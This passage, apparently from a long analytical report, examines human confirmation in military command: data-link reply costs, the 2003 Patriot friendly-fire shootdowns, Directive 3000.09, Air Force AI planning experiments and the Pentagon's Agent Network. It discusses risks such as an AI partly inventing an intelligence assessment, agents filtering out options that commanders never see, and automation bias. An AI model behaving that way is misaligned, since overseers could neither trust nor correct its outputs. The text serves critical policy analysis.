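The reply code alone doesn't prove that a person chose it, because a program could return WILCO as soon as a message arrived. Commercial software for tasking drones, such as Anduril's Lattice, uses several of the same reply names.

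### What the replies cost in bandwidth

Six codes fit into three bits, but a reply uses far more network capacity than that. Link 16 units take turns transmitting in time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, with 128 slots per second and 1,536 in a 12-second frame. These figures come from *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)* (Sorroche, 2005), a paper on a draft standard for simulating the network. Under the draft standard, machine receipts use assigned slots like any other message.

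Suppose that 200 agents each receive one order per frame and answer it with a machine receipt and a WILCO, each taking one slot. The replies take 400 slots, or 26% of the frame. If each order also takes a slot, the total is 600, or 39%. Link 16 units also report their own positions, nominally once every 12 seconds according to Sorroche. If each report takes one slot, the total rises to 800, or 52%, excluding radar tracks. A relay repeats each message in another slot, so if every message needed one relay, the 200 agents would need 1,600 slots, more than the frame contains.

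Link 16 can run several nets at once on different frequency-hopping patterns, but a terminal can use only one net in each time slot. Extra nets would not help a headquarters that had to receive all 400 replies through one terminal.

Most of each reply slot is unused. A slot can hold up to twelve 75-bit words, but two agents in different places can't share one without their signals colliding. An agent can put its own receipt and WILCO in the same slot, which halves the slots needed for replies to 200, or 13%. The receipt then has to wait for the decision, which could take a human operator a minute or more. A program that decides in a fraction of a second would delay the receipt very little, so combining the two replies suits software better than people.

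The slot schedule also limits how quickly software can answer. An agent with one slot per frame waits an average of 6 seconds for it, and at most 12, while the transmission itself takes less than 8 milliseconds. A faster program would hardly shorten the wait. Adding a second slot halfway through the frame would cut the average wait to 3 seconds but double the number of slots set aside.

Because planners assign slots in advance, an agent's slots stay empty when it has nothing to report. Planners could instead let all the agents use slots from a common pool as needed, but replies could then collide. If 200 agents each picked one of 400 slots at random, about 39% of them would pick a slot that another agent had also picked. In the more realistic simulations that Sorroche describes, when two messages share a slot, a receiver keeps only the one from the closest transmitter. The headquarters would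 therefore tend to lose replies from the agents farthest away.

### Why a unit may not answer

Jamming affects receivers, so it can block replies without blocking orders. A jammer near a headquarters may drown out the weak signals from distant drones while the headquarters' stronger transmitter still reaches them. The headquarters then receives no replies and repeats its orders. If it sends each of the 200 orders three times, they take 600 slots instead of 200, although every order got through the first time. Link 16 hops between frequencies, which makes jamming harder but not impossible.

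A reply can also reveal where a unit is. An enemy with direction-finding receivers in two places can locate the sender by plotting where the bearings cross, without decrypting the message. During the Second World War, German submarines reported to their headquarters by radio, and Allied ships used the transmissions to find them. A short transmission is harder to locate than a long one, but an agent that sent two replies every 12 seconds would transmit 600 times an hour.

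Machine receipts are the hardest replies to justify when a unit is hiding. The equipment transmits whenever an order arrives, so the sender determines the timing and may not know that an enemy aircraft is overhead. An operator, however, can delay a WILCO until the aircraft has gone. A commander can prevent automatic receipts by setting the unit's radio to receive only, but this also stops its other transmissions.

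Some aircraft have links that are harder to detect. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) describes one that connects F-22 fighters. It also describes the Multifunction Advanced Data Link, which is designed to let stealth aircraft work together without compromising their stealth. Replies over such a link carry less risk, but they reach only units with the same equipment. A headquarters with an ordinary Link 16 terminal would need a gateway between the two networks, which adds delay and another place where a reply could be lost.

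### Orders without a reply from every receiver

Navies have long sent orders to ships that can't safely answer. In a fleet broadcast, a shore station transmits messages for many ships at once, and the ships only listen. The US Navy ran such broadcasts, called Fox, during the Second World War. The station numbers its messages, so a crew that receives 41, 42 and 44 knows it missed 43 and can request a repeat later, when transmitting is safer.

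A ship cannot detect a gap in the message numbers until a later message arrives. If the ship misses message 44 and it is the last of the night, the sequence appears complete. The station can reduce this problem by regularly broadcasting a list of recent numbers. Unless the list also names the addressees, the ship will not know whether a missing message was addressed to it, and may break radio silence to request an order meant for someone else.

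Until a ship transmits, the shore station doesn't know whether the ship has received, understood or accepted an order. Its silence could mean that it is carrying out the order or that it has sunk. The commander has to rely on other evidence, such as a reconnaissance aircraft's sighting of the ship arriving where he sent it.

A drone force could use the same numbering on a two-way network, with agents replying only to request missing orders. If 2% of the 200 orders in a frame are lost, the agents send 4 requests instead of 200 machine receipts, which takes 0.3% of the frame instead of 13%. The sender can then repeat only those orders. But if an agent stays silent, the sender can't tell whether it has every order or has lost contact. A burst of interference that blocks one order to every agent could also trigger 200 requests at once, eliminating the saving. Continuous jamming might trigger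 none, because the agents would receive no later number to reveal the gap.

A heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals, removes some of this doubt. Under the draft standard that Sorroche describes, simulators at the lower levels of realism treat a unit as having dropped out of the network after 60 seconds without a position report, or about five missed reports. If orders were numbered, an agent could add to each position report the number of the latest order it had received with no gaps before it. This would confirm receipt of that order and all earlier ones without using an extra slot. The sender would learn of receipt up to 12 seconds later than with an immediate reply, and would not learn whether the agent had accepted the order. A unit under radio silence can't use this method, because a heartbeat reveals its position just as a reply would.

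Grouping replies lets the sender learn about acceptance using fewer time slots. Suppose the 200 agents work in 20 groups of ten, and each group's leader collects answers over a short-range link. If each agent has four possible answers, its reply takes two bits, so a leader can report on all ten agents in one 75-bit word. The 20 reports take 20 slots, or 1.3% of the frame. This is also an illustration, and it would need a purpose-built message format.

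The leader's report has to wait for the slowest agent or leave that agent out. If the report gets lost, the headquarters hears nothing about any of the ten agents. If the leader shortens the report further to "the group will comply", the headquarters doesn't learn which agents accepted, or whether one refused and the leader gave its job to another. The headquarters also relies on the leader to record the answers correctly. Nine of the agents no longer need to transmit over long distances, but the leader becomes easier to find and a more valuable target.

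With any of these methods, a force must decide in advance what a unit should do if it hears nothing. If an order to attack is lost, the unit usually waits, but if an order to cancel is lost, the attack goes ahead. A commander who can't receive replies can broadcast the cancellation repeatedly, but he won't know whether it has arrived. He could instead order the unit to attack only if it receives a fresh go-ahead shortly beforehand. A lost message would then stop the attack, but an enemy could also stop it by jamming the go-ahead.

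## Patriot air defence and the case for dropping human confirmation

A force that attacks only with fresh approval can usually wait for it, but air defenders often can't, because they have to fire before the incoming missile hits. Air defence is therefore the strongest case for letting a machine fire without human confirmation of each shot. It also offers unusually good evidence of the risks. Batteries of Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and British and American investigators published some of their findings.

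### How much time a crew has

A missile flying straight at a base at 1,000 metres per second will arrive 40 seconds after a radar first detects it 40 kilometres away. The crew have much less time than that to decide.

The other figures in this example are assumptions, not Patriot's real performance. The radar and computer need 8 seconds to track and classify the missile. The interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second, and the defenders want it to hit the missile at least 10 kilometres from the base. They might want that distance in case the missile carries a chemical warhead. In Iraq, the coalition aimed for high-altitude intercepts because of that concern, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

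| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight from detection to the base | 40 |
| Missile's last 10 km, after the latest acceptable intercept | −10 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 10 km | −10 |
| Tracking and classification | −8 |
| **Left for a decision** | **12** |
| One human approval | −5 |
| **To spare** | **7** |

If two missiles arrive together and one operator approves the shots in turn, he has 2 seconds to spare. With three missiles, the last approval comes 3 seconds late. The interceptor can still hit that missile, but only 8.5 kilometres from the base. Each further approval brings the intercept 2.5 kilometres closer, and the seventh would come after its missile had landed.

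The defenders could save time without removing the operator. He could approve all the shots with one decision, but that would include shots at any friendly aircraft the computer had mistaken for a missile. Earlier detection helps more. If a distant radar passes on the track when the missile is 80 kilometres away, the time for a decision rises from 12 seconds to 52, enough for ten approvals. The extra 40 seconds are more than the defenders would save by dropping approval for six missiles.

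Dropping approval may not be enough against a faster missile either. If the missile travels at 2,000 metres per second and is again first detected at 40 kilometres, even an automatic launch after 8 seconds would intercept it only 8 kilometres from the base.

### Approving a shot or vetoing it

Patriot has two main modes of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies targets and recommends engagements, but an operator has to order each one. In automatic mode, the computer launches interceptors at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

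The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can end an engagement.

Approval works like a blocking acknowledgement, because the system waits for the operator before firing. With a veto, the system fires if the operator does nothing, and the computer can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is busy with another target or whose console has failed.

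Suppose six targets appear at once in the example above. The operator has 12 seconds and needs 5 for each target, so he can check only two in either mode. If the system needs his approval, the other four get no interceptor in time. If he has only a veto, the system fires at those four without his check. The mode therefore determines whether an overloaded operator is more likely to let a missile through or let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft.

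The operator also needs time to use a veto. The computer could wait until the last useful moment to fire, which would give the operator the full 12 seconds but leave less time for a second shot if the first missed. If it fires immediately, the veto is of little use unless the operator can destroy the interceptor in flight.

A force can choose a mode that requires human approval even when a weapon can operate without it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack.

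### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The aircraft was beginning its descent, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the target an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They received no answer and fired in self-defence.

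The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply is a kind of automatic acknowledgement, and the Patriot software treated a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode successfully before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode,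 but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, five times as long as in the example above. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

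They also had little information from anywhere else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Human confirmation added very little to this shot because, as with the bomber strike near Kandahar, people checked the decision against the same faulty information that had produced it.

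The American investigation blamed the failed transponder, the device that answers IFF challenges. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but listed those rules among the contributory factors. The British account seems more useful for preventing another accident, since a crew that correctly follows bad rules will repeat the mistake.

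The Board made 12 recommendations, including further research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who use it. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and response with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. Procedures already existed for returning without a working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not use them because they didn't know their IFF had failed.

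### The F/A-18 and the rarity of real missiles

In April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not explain how the error occurred or how long the crew had to act.

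The summary identifies three problems behind the friendly-fire incidents as a group. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a different kind of war.

Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board describes this as 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about 0.005% of the sorties but 18% of the eleven targets that the summary describes. When real targets are this rare, even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about a substantial share of the targets it identifies.

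The Board's main remedy for Patriot itself was more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to IFF, better exchange of information between systems, and safe return corridors for aircraft.

More human control would not have prevented every mistake. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot radar after mistaking it for part of an enemy missile system. The battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Like the crew who shot down the Tornado, the pilot acted on bad information under apparent threat.

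### Saturation attacks

Supporters of automatic fire point to saturation attacks, in which an enemy launches more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time. The Defense Science Board accepted this argument, describing Patriot's automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, as "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". Patriot also did its main job well in Iraq, where the Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

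Whether human approval is worth the delay depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Suppose approval prevents half of the mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, but the delay lets through one missile in twenty. In a war like 2003's, approval would save one aircraft and let through about half a missile on average. If the enemy fired 900 missiles and the number of friendly flights stayed the same, approval would still save one aircraft but let through 45 missiles. Approval looks worthwhile in the first war but very hard to defend in the second.

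This suggests using semi-automatic mode most of the time and switching to automatic when a heavy attack begins. But the first salvo may come without warning and be the largest. A commander who worries about this might leave automatic mode on all day, including the many hours when only friendly aircraft are in the air. An enemy could also exploit automatic fire by sending cheap decoys to use up the interceptors.

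The Board expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. It still recommended more operator oversight of major actions. Automatic fire may be necessary during the heaviest attacks, but the experience of 2003 is a poor reason to make it the default.

### An opponent who does not wait

Proponents also argue that a force that pauses for approval will lose to one that doesn't. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) claims that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees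 Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The argument is convincing when the opponent's speed sets the deadline, as it does for an incoming missile. It is much weaker for an attack on a fixed target. A commander can spend a minute checking his own strike on a fuel depot even if enemy software can choose targets in two seconds, because the depot will still be there. The minute does matter if the target is a mobile launcher that is about to fire.

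Some of the Pentagon's arguments about speed concern much longer delays. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" as he announced a new command to build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That month he also signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo is meant to get equipment to units faster and leaves the rules for using it in operations unchanged. A force can shorten procurement by weeks and still give an operator five seconds to approve a shot.

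The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The doctrine's statement about completely autonomous systems is therefore better read as a forecast than as a description of current practice.

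Sometimes the enemy makes approval impossible by jamming the link that would carry it. In February 2025, Russia deployed an attack drone, the V2U, that can operate without a radio link and reportedly chooses its own targets. When such a weapon has no link, its operators can control it only before launch.

### Approval given in advance

The strongest argument that automatic weapons can stay under human control is that a person can approve the shots beforehand. A commander limits the weapon to a place, a period and a type of target, then switches it on. For example, he might let a Patriot battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles approaching a base between 02:00 and 04:00, when he expects no friendly aircraft.

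Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this kind. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

An advantage of advance approval is that the commander is not under pressure and may have hours, instead of 12 seconds, to consult lawyers and test the classification criteria against recorded flights of friendly aircraft. Such a test might well have shown that a descending Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

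But advance approval moves the human check earlier, when the commander can approve only a description of a target without knowing what will match it. The Patriot criteria and self-defence rules of 2003 worked partly like an advance approval, and the Tornado fitted the description. A mistake in shared criteria can also affect every battery that uses them, whereas an operator's mistake usually affects one engagement.

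An advance approval can also go out of date. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the approval still allows the drones to hunt for them one by one.

A short time limit reduces this problem. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 5 minutes, the area is only about 20 square kilometres. Ballistic missiles are easier to describe in advance than scattered tanks, but the friendly air traffic around them can still change. A damaged aircraft might return to base at 02:30, when the commander expected none.

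Someone must therefore watch for changes after the approval and be able to withdraw it. The Pentagon may not always plan for this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials working on military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it is weak evidence of how common the gap is.

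### What Directive 3000.09 allows

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the previous version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which in some cases can consist of setting the system's limits and supervising it.

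Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they meet certain conditions:

- They must be for local defence of installations with personnel or platforms with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles.
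- They may select and engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- An operator must be able to step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

The exemption covers only this senior review, so the weapons must still pass testing, a legal review and the ordinary approval process. For other autonomous weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

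Automatic missile defence fits this exemption well. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and the crew who shot down the Tornado intended to hit a missile. Being able to step in would not have helped an operator who had no reason to doubt that the target was a missile.

The 2023 version remained in force throughout 2025. On 5 June 2026 (EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026), the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and there appear to have been no public reports of a new version by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April.

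Reliability may matter more to the next version than any general argument about speed. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon, according to the same report.

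## US Air Force planning experiments and the Pentagon's Agent Network

Staff planning an air strike usually have more time than a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile. If they take 15 minutes to write the plan, a minute spent approving it hardly matters. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that produces such plans in seconds, and in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents intended to give commanders options at a similar speed. Pentagon officials say people still make every decision, but critics doubt that anyone can properly check options that arrive so quickly.

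### Plans in eight seconds

The Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It reported that in the first, AI made planning about seven times faster without adding mistakes.

For the second, software teams had two weeks to build their tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the results as Major General Robert Claude described them to reporters. The task was to plan in detail how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Military staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about 8 seconds. The software was 400 times faster per plan, and a commander's wait for a set of options fell by a factor of 120.

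Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude did not say how many, but he described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. He thought developers could reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks, but that a person would still have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the unit's public affairs office, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. She also describes a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. The two accounts of accuracy can both be true if the staff made about as many mistakes as the software, but neither account includes the staff's error rate.

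Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw accounted for about two thirds of that program's invalid recommendations. Producing more options gives little protection against a flaw like this. Ten plans that each had an independent 30% chance of failing would all fail about six times in a million, but ten plans that share a mistaken assumption about the weather can all fail together.

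The software also produced more solutions than anyone could read. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reviewing one tool's solutions at a minute each would take a person over 100 hours. In practice, another program would have to discard nearly all of them before a person saw the rest.

### The best system against the average staff

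Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third experiment, held in September 2025, in which seven teams (six from companies and one from the Air Force) worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes, and it was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Evaluators judged 97% of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

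These are the Air Force's own figures, and they aren't fully consistent. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, but producing a plan in under a minute would require a cut of about 95%. The Air Force may have timed different tasks. Henley doesn't say how many plans the evaluators scored, what made a plan viable or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The number of plans matters a good deal. If the best system produced 33 plans and one failed, its score would be 97%, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

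The comparison is also between the best of several systems and what seems to be the combined result for all the staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the 97% score had reworked the spreadsheets and rewritten the text beforehand so that its software could read them.

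The one-minute figure excludes the time spent on that preparation. Leaving it out may be fair if a force can prepare its data once and use them for hundreds of plans, but less so if the enemy does something the data do not cover. The organisers also added weather effects by hand, because their simulation could not fully include them. DASH-3 therefore provides little evidence on whether the developers had fixed the weather errors of DASH-2.

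Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), but he said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests she expected to correct them before anyone flew them.

### What a one-minute check costs

If a person spends 60 seconds checking a plan before approving it, the check's share of the total time depends on how long the other steps take.

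| Case | Planning | Check | Flight to the target | Check's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write the plan | 16 minutes | 60 seconds | Not counted | 6% |
| Software writes the plan | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | Not counted | 88% |
| Software writes the plan, aircraft at a distant base | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 minutes | Under 2% |
| Software writes the plan, armed drone nearby | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 minutes | 32% |

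The check takes a minute in every row. It looks like a large share of the time in the second row only because the table leaves out the flight. With an hour's flight included, the software shortens the whole mission from 77 minutes to about 61, and dropping the check as well would save one more minute. The share of the total time that human confirmation takes therefore depends on the slowest remaining step, which for a distant target is the flight.

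Planning has other slow steps. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a unit can carry out. If people needed just one minute for each of the other twelve, the check would take about 8% of the planning time. It would become the main delay only after software had sped up most of the other steps.

A commander can sometimes keep the check from delaying the mission by sending the aircraft off while the staff check the plan, and letting the crew attack only after approval. This works for some mistakes, such as a poor choice of route, but not if the plan calls for the wrong sensor or weapon, because the ground crew will already have loaded it.

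If checking each plan takes a minute, the staff's three plans are ready after 19 minutes and the software's ten after about 10, which reduces the software's speed advantage from a factor of 120 to less than two. Checking only three of the software's ten plans would raise the factor to about six, provided that someone or something can pick three good ones.

The break-even rule for blocking replies gives a rough idea of when a one-minute check is worthwhile. If the check catches half of the unworkable plans, it takes 400 seconds of checking to catch each one when 30% of plans are bad, and 4,000 seconds when 3% are bad. An aircraft that flies an hour to a target and an hour back for nothing wastes 7,200 seconds. On these assumptions, the check is worthwhile even for the best DASH-3 system, unless the target is about to move or fire. But the 50% catch rate is a guess, and subtle errors may take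 an expert more than a minute to find.

None of these figures covers the choice of target. In DASH-2, as Henley describes it, the software started with a target someone had already identified, so a workable plan for bombing the wrong building could have counted as valid.

### What Agent Network does

Agent Network covers more of the process, including the search for targets. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced it on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. For example, an agent might detect a missile launcher leaving its shelter, look up which aircraft are close enough and suggest two ways to respond.

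The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the US military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The office says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two main contractors are Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already brings together intelligence for targeting, and Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. Units are meant to draw agents from a common network instead of each building its own tools.

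The announcement states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Each option on the screen is a proposal that the commander confirms before tasking begins. The agents may still do much of the selecting. If they find 200 possible targets and show the commander five, he can reject any of the five but may never learn why the other 195 were left out.

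The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development. The announcement included no test results, error rates or dates, and no estimate of how long commanders would have to consider each option. The DASH results can't provide this information because they come from different software that had narrower jobs and used a prepared set of data.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that CDAO would define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for all the projects in this programme and report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. These metrics would measure how quickly the Pentagon gets AI to its users, so a project could score very well even if its agents gave poor advice.

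Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives some reasons for doubt. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models perform a limited number of operations for each token, or piece of text, they process, so they can't reliably solve a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. The objection is weaker for agents that pass hard calculations to ordinary software, such as a program that works out fuel use.

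Keeping track of agents is probably a more serious problem. A Defense Department intelligence security official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that monitoring every agent's performance was a major challenge. If nobody knows how often a given agent is wrong, a commander can't tell which of its proposals need more than a glance.

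Army Cyber Command has taken a slower approach with agents on its computer networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of their work. His staff check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and give them more freedom as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). This gives the command a record of each agent's mistakes before it decides which checks to drop. Such a record is harder to build for air strikes, which are much rarer than routine network tasks and whose results can take weeks to establish.

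### The dispute over rushed approval

The Pentagon tells its critics that people make the decisions. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions, but according to Lyngaas it sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. An officer could therefore have the final say and full legal responsibility, yet still approve everything the software proposes.

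At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes one way that approval could fail. An AI system might partly invent an intelligence assessment that leads to a recommendation, and someone might then approve the recommendation in seconds. Hehir adds that people tend to trust software too much, which is known as automation bias. This danger also exists at slower speeds, since the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the computer's classification.

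Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon was choosing to sprint with scissors. He treated the pace as partly a choice, which is truer of many strikes on fixed targets than of missile defence.

Defenders of faster targeting reply that much of the lost time was clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move possible targets by hand between eight or nine systems, and that Maven now does this work in one. This seems the best argument for the software, since copying coordinates takes little judgment and introduces errors. The time saved could also give staff longer to check targets, if commanders don't use all of it to strike more targets.

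In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) quotes Army Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel as saying that a new command system handles requests for artillery fire faster and more accurately than before. He gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his claim.

Scale AI, which builds planning agents for the Pentagon, makes a broader claim in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), which compares a force with such agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of his opponent's. Tadross and Jonker want commanders to move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", which usually means supervising the system instead of approving each step. The company would profit from this change, and the chess comparison leaves out the time needed to carry out each move. If aircraft each need an hour to reach the target,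 a staff that plans three times as fast doesn't get three times as many strikes from them.

Their other example gives even less reason to hurry an approval. They complain that US operational plans take two years to write. If agents cut that to a month, a commander could spend a week reviewing the plan and still have it almost two years sooner.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also points towards supervision. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. If this meant attacks went ahead unless someone objected, commanders would have only a veto, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

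War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that Western armed forces can't maintain their present standard of oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign oversight and agree now which judgments must stay with people. The claim about speed seems too strong for targets that take an hour to reach, but the recommendation is sensible either way, because a commander under attack is badly placed to decide which checks to drop.

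Measuring how well staff catch faulty plans could settle much of this dispute. Without such figures, neither side can show how useful a one-minute approval is. The organisers of an exercise could hide faulty plans among sound ones and count how many the staff catch in ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes. Cardosi's studies did something similar for air traffic control when they counted the readback errors that controllers missed. Counting how often commanders reject proposals would not be enough, since good proposals deserve approval.

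### The school strike in Minab

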